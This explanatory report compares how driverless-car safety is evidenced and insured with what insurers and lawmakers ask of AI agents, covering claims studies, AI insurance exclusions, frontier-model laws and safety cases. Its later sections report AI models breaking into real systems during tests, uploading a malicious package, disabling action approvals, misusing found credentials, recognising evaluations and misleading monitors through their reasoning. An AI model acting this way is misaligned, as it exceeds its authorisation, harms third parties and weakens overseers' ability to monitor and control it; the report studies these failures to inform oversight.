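Waymo's sensors could also bias the comparison. Waymo can defend a doubtful claim with video and measurements, while an ordinary driver often has only their own account. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from better evidence after a crash. But people may be more willing to pursue a claim against a company with Alphabet's money, which would make Waymo's claims record look worse.

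Jang's June 2026 review of this research cites no later claims study. By then Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, more than ten times the distance in the earlier study. If injury claims had continued at the same rate, Waymo would have had about 21, and the interval for the reduction would narrow to roughly 88% to 95%. Waymo and Swiss Re could settle much of the remaining doubt by publishing the actual number of injury claims.

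Neither study shows that Swiss Re agreed to insure Waymo's fleet. The companies described a research partnership, and their announcements of the results mention no insurance policy. An error in the research would embarrass Swiss Re, but an insurer that had based its premiums on the research would have to pay the extra claims. Waymo's announcement also quotes a possible insurer, Chris Moore, president of the Lloyd's of London insurance syndicate Apollo ibott. He called the result "a staggering benchmark", but the quote doesn't show that Apollo ibott agreed to provide cover.

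### Why fewer claims may not mean cheap insurance

The Swiss Re studies count claims but omit their cost. The next table adds invented average costs of $6,000 for a property claim and $30,000 for an injury claim. The last column uses the upper limits of Waymo's intervals.

| | Human drivers | Waymo's record | Waymo's upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property claims per million miles | 3.08 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
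| Injury claims per million miles | 1.03 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Expected cost per million miles | $49,000 | $4,500 | $12,600 |

On these figures, an insurer could charge Waymo a quarter of the price for human drivers and still be covered if chance produced more claims than expected. But one $10 million judgment every 100 million miles would add $100,000 per million miles, twice the cost of the human drivers' claims. At Waymo's current rate of about 4 million miles a week, that would be one such judgment about every six months. The record in the 2024 study is too short to rule this out, because a fleet with that risk would still have a 78% chance of driving 25.3 million miles without such a judgment.

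Very large judgments against ordinary drivers are unusual. A California driver's insurance may cover only $30,000 for each injured person, and few drivers own enough to make suing for more worthwhile. A technology company can pay far more, and a jury may be angrier at a company that put faulty software on the road than at a person who made a mistake. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including about $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

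Insurers call very large jury awards "nuclear verdicts". Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce what robotaxi insurers lose in American courts. The warning is plausible, but underwriters benefit from high premiums, and nobody has published enough robotaxi settlements to test it. Weightmans, a British law firm, expects that a few prominent crashes, especially ones that hurt children or other pedestrians, could raise insurance prices across the market.

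Shared software also makes insurance more expensive. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 40 a year and will rarely see more than 55. Now suppose instead that the only risk is a software fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and produces a claim from every car. The average is still 40 claims a year, but on average 99 years in 100 have none and one has 4,000. The insurer has to hold far more money in reserve in the second case, and customers pay for it through higher premiums.

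How much the insurer owes then depends heavily on how the policy defines an "event". Under a policy that pays up to $5 million per event, a bad update that causes 50 crashes would cost the insurer at most $5 million if the update counts as one event, but up to $250 million if each crash counts separately. Insurance Business' *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches* predicts that reinsurers will examine these definitions closely, and also look at how a motor policy, a product liability policy and a cyber policy would share the same loss.

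### Who insures the fleets?

In September 2026, Waymo announced an agreement making Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, its insurance partner for Europe. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, says the work starts in Germany and includes fleet, general liability and product liability insurance. PYMNTS reports that Allianz will provide cover for launches in Munich and London.

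Allianz's partnership with Waymo is stronger evidence of acceptance than the Swiss Re studies, since Allianz would have its own money at risk. But the terms aren't public. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, lists what the companies plan to do, including joint research on crash analysis and safety modeling, but gives no price, limit or exclusion. Allianz could be taking on most of the risk or only a small share.

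Allianz's *Why Your Next Car Won't Drive Itself* explains one reason to start with fleets. A robotaxi can stay inside a mapped area where conditions are fairly predictable, whereas a private car has to work wherever its owner goes. A fleet also gives the insurer one customer who holds all the data and can stop every car at once if something goes wrong.

Tesla has told investors in its annual reports that it generally self-insures against product liability claims over its vehicles, which means it expects to pay them from company funds. When it does, no outside underwriter has to be satisfied with the software. Tesla's decision shows that it is willing to bear the cost of its own crashes, but a company that was overconfident about its software could make the same decision.

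People who buy a Tesla Cybercab must arrange their own insurance. *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026) describes a policy that the insurer Roamly is offering them. Car insurers ordinarily rely heavily on the customer's age, driving record and past claims. None of these predicts how a Cybercab will drive, because its owner never drives it. The insurer needs Tesla's crash and mileage data instead.

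Federal law requires a company that carries general freight between states for hire to have at least $750,000 of liability cover, whether or not its trucks have drivers. A serious crash with a loaded truck can easily cost several times that. An insurer has little reason to study the software closely for a minimum policy, because its possible loss is so small. It has much more reason to do so when a freight customer insists on a limit of many millions.

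Insurers have been more open about the data they want. NAMIC, a trade group for American insurers, responded to the IIHS review of Waymo's crashes by asking for "credible claims data". *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the group wants figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on the cost of repairs before insurers price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. Repair costs matter because a minor collision can destroy a lidar sensor that costs far more than a bumper. Insurance Business expects underwriters of London's robotaxis to ask for incident response plans as well, which would show how quickly a company can stop a fault from spreading.

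### Half price when the software drives

Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving is on, PYMNTS reports. A customer who normally pays 10 cents a mile and uses the software for 600 of 1,000 miles would pay $70 instead of $100.

Lemonade's discount could be the right price even if the software makes no difference to safety. Drivers may use the software mostly on freeways and in good weather, where crashes are rarer anyway. If those miles would be half as risky with a person driving, Lemonade could halve the price and lose nothing. To find out whether the software itself reduces risk, Lemonade would have to compare similar trips with the software on and off.

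The discount, like Tesla's own crash figures, covers software supervised by a human, so it provides almost no evidence about the safety of a Cybercab with no human in control.

Lemonade must also decide whether to count a crash against the miles driven by the software or those driven by a human. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel one second before impact, the car is under human control when it hits. Di Lillo and colleagues counted a collision against the software if it had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact. An insurer that looked only at the moment of impact would make the software appear safer and human driving more dangerous.

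A company may also set a low price to win customers. Lemonade competes with Tesla's own insurance business for the same drivers, and it can raise the price later if claims are worse than it hoped. Unless it publishes its claims data, outsiders can't tell how much of the 50% comes from evidence and how much from competition. Still, Lemonade will lose money if its estimate is badly wrong, unlike most people who make claims about Tesla's software.

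### In Britain, the insurer pays first

When no human was driving, an injured person can have difficulty proving who was at fault. It might be the fleet's operator, the software developer or the maker of a sensor, and proving it may take engineers and access to the car's data. Britain addressed this problem in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, before it had any driverless taxis. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

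Suppose a driverless taxi brakes too late and injures a cyclist, whose losses come to £200,000. The cyclist has to show that the taxi caused the accident while driving itself, but not which component or line of code failed. The insurer pays the cyclist, and if it later finds that a supplier's faulty radar caused the delay, it can sue the supplier for the £200,000.

The insurer can reduce or refuse payment to an owner who altered the software without permission, or who failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, and can then seek the money from the owner. The rule applies only to vehicles the government recognizes as able to drive themselves, so its effect depends on the approvals due under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

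Allianz wants the same order of payment elsewhere. In the company's *Safety, trust, and liability*, its autonomous vehicle specialist Stefan Sellschopp argues that whoever puts a vehicle on the road should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without negligence. Germany already holds a vehicle's keeper strictly liable. It also doubled the maximum compensation when it legalized automated driving in 2017 (*Governing autonomous vehicles*, 2018).

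The British rule does not set how safe a car must be before it may operate, but it gives the insurer, which has money and expert staff, a reason to investigate each serious crash. The insurer recovers its payout only if it can show what went wrong. An injured cyclist could rarely afford that investigation. But the insurer and the developer may settle in private, and the regulator would then need its own power to see the insurer's findings.

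## What evidence do insurers and lawmakers now ask of AI agents?

Britain makes a driverless car's insurer pay the victim first. American insurers have moved in the opposite direction on AI agents. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let them refuse to pay for many losses that AI causes. A few specialists will insure an agent if it passes their tests. Lawmakers have mostly asked developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, although bills before Congress would require much more.

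These demands vary in how much a company has to prove. It may have to disclose its precautions, produce test results, have someone independent check its work, or get an official's approval before releasing the product.

### Standard policies can now exclude AI

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures someone, damages their property or harms them in certain other ways, such as libel. Insurers usually base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. About 86% of US property and casualty policies contain some ISO wording, according to IWINS's *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies*.

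ISO's new forms include three AI exclusions. CG 40 47, the broadest, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes libel. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to coverage for products a business has sold and work it has finished.

Suppose a hardware store uses an AI agent to answer customers and order stock. The table shows how the store's general liability insurer would probably treat four mistakes by the agent.

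| What the agent does | Standard policy | With CG 40 48 | With CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer to mix two cleaners that give off toxic gas | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Publishes a false claim that a rival sells stolen tools | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Orders 10,000 drills nobody wants | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deletes a supplier's customer database | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

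General liability insurance never covered the last two losses, because it doesn't pay for a business's own bad purchases, and ISO's wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. The exclusions therefore don't change coverage for some of the mistakes an office agent is most likely to make, and a business has to look to other policies for those. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption from an AI failure, and that cyber or technology errors-and-omissions policies may cover some privacy claims.

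The forms define generative AI as a model trained on data that can "create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition includes almost any agent that runs on a language model. The phrase "arising out of" is harder to apply. If an employee follows an agent's bad advice about stacking shelves and a shelf falls on a customer, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of AI or careless stacking.

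An AI exclusion requires no evidence from the customer, so a store that has tested its agent 10,000 times loses the same cover as one that has never tested it. But the exclusion forms are optional, and an insurer could leave them out for a customer with good test results. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that filings to use such exclusions were rising in July 2026. How widely insurers apply them may not be clear until policies come up for renewal.

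### What specialist insurers test

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI tools since 2018, under the name aiSure. A company that sells an AI tool promises its customers a measurable result, for example that the tool will catch 95% of fraudulent card payments. Munich Re's specialists examine the model and its test data, then estimate how likely it is to miss the target. If the tool misses, the insurance pays what the seller owes its customers. This works well when both sides can count the errors, but it is harder to apply to an agent that does tasks as different as booking travel and editing software.

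Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy pays damages and legal fees if someone sues because the model performed worse than expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the *Financial Times* the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer from a chatbot that was still 95% accurate would not trigger a payout. The first assessment therefore affects both the price and what counts as a failure.

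The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, designed its standard, AIUC-1, specifically for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks whether a company has the required safeguards, and testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse the software tools it controls. A certificate lasts a year, but the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

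| Provider | What is tested | Who tests, and how often | Loss covered | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Whether a tool reaches a promised level of performance | Munich Re, before it offers cover; results during the policy decide whether it pays | What the seller owes when the tool falls short | Testing, outside review |
| Armilla and Lloyd's insurers | How reliably a model performs | Armilla, before cover starts | Damages and legal fees when a model gets worse and someone sues | Testing, outside review |
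| AIUC | An agent's safeguards and its resistance to attack | Outside auditor every year; technical tests at least every three months | Losses from agent failures, such as false information and leaked data | Testing, outside review |

AIUC's method comes closest to testing an agent as customers use it. A language model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a company's bank account, so testing the model alone would miss much of the risk. Even with quarterly tests, a company that switches its agent to a new model the day after a test could rely on old results for almost three months, unless the change triggers an earlier test.

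AIUC both writes the standard and offers insurance to companies that meet it. This gives it a reason to test for the failures that lead to claims, but also a reason to let more agents pass, since each company whose agent passes is a possible customer. Claims data would show which reason matters more. If certified agents cost insurers much less in claims than uncertified ones, the certificate would be good evidence of safety.

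### What developers must show under current law

California, New York and the European Union have rules for companies that train the most powerful models, known as frontier models. A startup that builds a payroll agent on someone else's model generally has no duties under these rules, though its agent could pay the wrong people.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it. Later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and internationally, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

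California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

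New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires much the same documents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed this ban when they amended the act to resemble California's law.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must evaluate its model for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and usually has to bring in independent evaluators. It then sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is and what would invalidate the explanation.

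| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office | Disclosure |
| Evaluation of the model | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | Required for systemic risks | Testing |
| Independent evaluators | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role | Optional | Usually required | Outside review |
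| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Disclosure |
| Official consent before release | No | No | No | Prior approval |

The EU comes closest to a review before release because its officials receive the developer's argument and can ask questions. But the developer can release the model without waiting for their response. If the Commission later finds the risk too high, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

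The state laws set a high threshold for reporting incidents. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a coding agent wiped a hospital's appointment records, causing $5 million in damage but no injuries, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it to the state. By contrast, the operator of a driverless car has to tell federal regulators about a scraped bumper if the damage exceeds $1,000.

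Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count it as an incident when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. A federal draft from June 2026 left these cases out, but it also dropped the requirement that other incidents cause actual harm. A regulator would want to combine the two, because the federal draft would catch more near misses but the state laws are better at catching deceptive models.

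Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, gave a recent example of a gap in these laws when she said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (quoted in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A break-in that injured nobody and did not involve deceiving the developer could fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, although an insurer or regulator would want that kind of warning.

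### Who would evaluate a model under the federal bills?

No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, and the Trump administration has relied on executive action instead. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but a company can meet that deadline before an auditor has examined anything.

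Congress is considering three main proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who evaluates the models and who has to prove what.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft appeared, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version sorted developers into tiers, with more duties at each level, and provided for annual independent audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

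Under both versions, independent verification organizations would check developers' work. Their independence is a concern, as it is with the technical services that European carmakers pay. The July version would have Congress's audit agency report every year on whether the organizations were independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such a report could expose a lenient evaluator, but only after that evaluator had reviewed some models.

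The July bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Imminent catastrophic risk is a far higher bar than the DMV's "imminent hazard" test for driverless cars, which the risk of a single severe injury can meet.

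The FRONTIER Act's fines would be much larger than those under state law. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, California and New York cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, while the July bill allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service carried the announcement). It would create a licensing system for advanced models. Independent organizations would evaluate each model, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the developer would need the government's approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

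The SAFE AI Act would rely much less on private evaluators. Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Testing before internal use matters because a model can damage a company's own systems, or escape from them, before it is released.

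Under the draft, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. No driverless-car regulator has tried to impose such limits on research itself.

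The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a bank's computers during a test, the bank could claim its losses from the developer. Developers would then need insurance or enough money to pay such claims, and an insurer that covered a developer would have a reason to ask for test results. If an insurer used the broadest ISO exclusion, the developer would have to find that cover elsewhere.

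Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one then before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

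| Proposal | Who evaluates | What has to happen before a model is blocked | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Disclosure, outside review |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Nothing; the model stays off the market until the developer wins approval | Outside review, prior approval |
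| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside the company | The Commerce Secretary judges it unacceptably dangerous | Disclosure, testing, outside review |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators without a license | The government persuades a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Outside review |

The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators can't tell whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait or produce better evidence. Under Anthropic's bill, it could release the model, because the government could hardly prove an imminent catastrophe from an unclear test. The result would probably be the same under the FRONTIER Act, though an official would decide instead of a judge. Under the SAFE AI Act, the outcome would depend on federal standards that nobody has written yet.

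None of these proposals is law. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but criticize its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until mid-2028.

### Safety cases for AI models

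The EU demands that developers explain why their risks are acceptable, which is close to demanding a safety case. Since 2024, researchers have been working out what a safety case for an AI model would look like. Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

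Inability is the easiest of these to test. The UK's AI Security Institute published a template for it in November 2024, with cyberattacks as the example. The developer lists the ways its model could help an attacker, then picks tasks the model would have to complete in each case. If the model fails tasks easier than a real attack, it presumably can't carry out the attack either. The argument doesn't hold if the testers gave the model poor tools or the model failed on purpose. It also can't be used for a model that has already hacked a real company.

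An argument from control assumes that the model might cause harm if it could. In January 2025, researchers from the UK institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, sketched one for a company's internal agent that might try to steal data. One team plays a hostile agent and tries to get data out, while another runs the monitoring meant to stop it. The company then has to argue that a real agent would do no better than the first team.

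Suppose the first team makes 300 attempts and the monitors stop them all. The rule of three then gives 95% confidence that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But a capable agent might find a method that the team never considered, and the 300 attempts don't limit how often that method would succeed. The parked-van safety case had the same weakness.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels, a company governance body must find its safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. The company both writes and judges the safety case, as Waymo does for its own software.

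Anthropic has published the closest thing to a complete safety case for a model in use. In a pilot report released in October 2025, it argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low" but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own. It gave several reasons, including that the model showed no consistent hidden goals and that monitoring would probably catch serious attempts. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, though not with every argument.

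Anthropic couldn't have used the pilot report to justify releasing Claude Opus 4, because the model had been on sale since May. In February 2026, the company published a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 within days of the launch. Its own policy called for such a report once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached a certain level of skill at AI research. Anthropic didn't need a regulator to accept the report, and it could have released the model even if every outside reader had found the argument unconvincing.

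## Which kinds of evidence carry over from cars to AI agents?

Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two engineers who have spent years on driverless cars, think AI developers can learn much more from cars than how to write a safety case.

### What Cummings and Koopman recommend

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, and that the resulting failures are hard to predict. She also warns that AI lacks judgment when information is missing, that models go out of date, and that one stalled car can disrupt a whole street. She recommends that agencies set "reasonable operating boundaries" and issue permits to match. Her slides, *Deploying AI*, apply the same lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

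One of her examples is a Cruise car that hit the back of a bus in March 2023. The software had used the size of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, but the bus was articulated, and the software rejected the lidar data that showed its true length. An accounting agent could fail similarly when a customer changes its invoice format.

Later evidence weakens some of her claims. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but IIHS later found that Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate. Her doubts about AI's judgment are also hard to reconcile with Waymo's injury record. But the San Francisco power outage and the closed freeway lanes support her warnings about disruption and unexpected failures.

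In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman also says the lessons of robotaxis apply to anything with AI in it. Koopman (2024) said in a talk that being safer than human drivers on average is "only a starting point". He also wanted companies to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and to state their release criteria in advance. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) similarly asked for clear certification criteria before release, and warned that an impressive demonstration is no substitute for testing.

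Some people think a better average is enough, because extra conditions can delay a system that already prevents injuries, and people can die as a result. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier weighs this kind of argument against the objection, drawn from drug trials, that a company whose cancer drug kills a patient can't excuse itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both compelling.

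### Operating limits that didn't hold

The operating boundaries Cummings wants are easier to enforce on a car than on an agent, because a robotaxi leaves its operational design domain (ODD) at the speed of traffic and in public view, while an agent with an internet connection can reach a computer on another continent within a second.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Each test was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and they incorrectly stated that it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open.

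Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realized the internet was real.

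Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

California makes an applicant certify that its cars *cannot* drive themselves outside their operational design domain (ODD). Telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't meet that standard. Closing the connection and having someone test that it is closed would come much closer. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

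An agent that needs the internet to do its job can't be isolated from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there. The limits on such an agent have to come from what its accounts and passwords allow it to do.

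Clearer instructions also help. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the lower rate, about 40 of every 10,000 such runs would still involve malicious actions.

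### Interventions and approvals

The closest equivalent to a disengagement is a moment when a person or a monitoring program stops an agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each proposed action and can deny it. Anthropic tested this classifier on the break-ins and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's.

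Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model behaved better. California's disengagement counts had the same flaw, because they depended on when each company told its test drivers to take over.

An AI agent's written reasoning can influence the monitor that checks its actions, a problem that cars never posed for their test drivers. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

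Human approvals are also hard to interpret. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day. An employee who reads every request might refuse four, while one who approves them without reading would refuse none, and the second employee's agent would appear to have a perfect record. An agent may also turn off the approval step. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. Without asking, the model gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval of individual actions.

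Intervention counts are therefore a poor way to rank agents, but accounts of individual interventions are worth collecting because customers can learn from them which credentials to secure. For example, OpenAI describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra, while looking into duplicate notifications, found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

### Benchmarks and sandbox tests

A good benchmark score has the same weakness as a billion simulated miles, because both depend on which situations the testers chose. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorized target when a task was hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs when given the vaguer instructions in the UK institute's exercises.

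Anthropic's audit before release gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave. The company had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Similarly, Waymo's scenarios missed a quarter of the predicted collisions that road testing revealed.

A language model can recognize that it is being tested even if nobody intended it to. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Waymo's software doesn't notice that it is in a simulator and drive more carefully as a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

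Newer models do this often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior in these tests were not substantial evidence either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found even more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November. These measurements rely heavily on what a model writes down, so they can miss awareness that doesn't appear in its writing.

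A regulator can't just correct a test score for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the bias could go in either direction. The model might behave well because it suspects a test, or recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of those it treated at least part of the situation as fake. The situation was in fact simulated, so the 82% may overstate the danger in real use. But during the original incident, the model had also called the real internet a simulation.

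OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that closely resembles replaying recorded drives and reduces the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. Researchers took real conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

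The researchers also checked their forecasts against what happened after release, which California doesn't require for driving simulators. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. One forecast missed by much more, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser as a calculator and present this as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they did better for behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

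In replay tests of agents, as in those of cars, the rest of the world can't react to what the new software does. OpenAI can't safely let a replayed agent send real emails or delete real files, so another model simulates the responses. The method also can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and the worst failures may be rarer than that.

### How many tasks would bound a one-in-a-million failure?

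For AI agents, the equivalent of a crash rate is the number of serious failures per task. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its agent destroys data or moves money without permission in fewer than one task in a million. By the rule of three, it needs 3 million logged tasks without such a failure. For a service that handles 100,000 tasks a day, the table shows how the requirement grows under less favorable conditions.

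| Condition | Tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, and the logs reveal every failure | 3 million | 30 days |
| One failure | 4.7 million | 47 days |
| No failures found, but monitoring detects only half of them | 6 million | 60 days |
| No failures found, but monitoring detects one in ten | 30 million | 10 months |
| No failures with a new tool that the agent uses in 1% of tasks | 300 million | 8 years |

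The last row shows why the result no longer applies when the agent's tools change. After 3 million clean tasks, a company might connect its agent to a payment system, which none of those tasks used. After 3 million more clean tasks, the agent will have used the payment system in only 30,000 of them, enough to show only that the failure rate for payments is at most one in 10,000.

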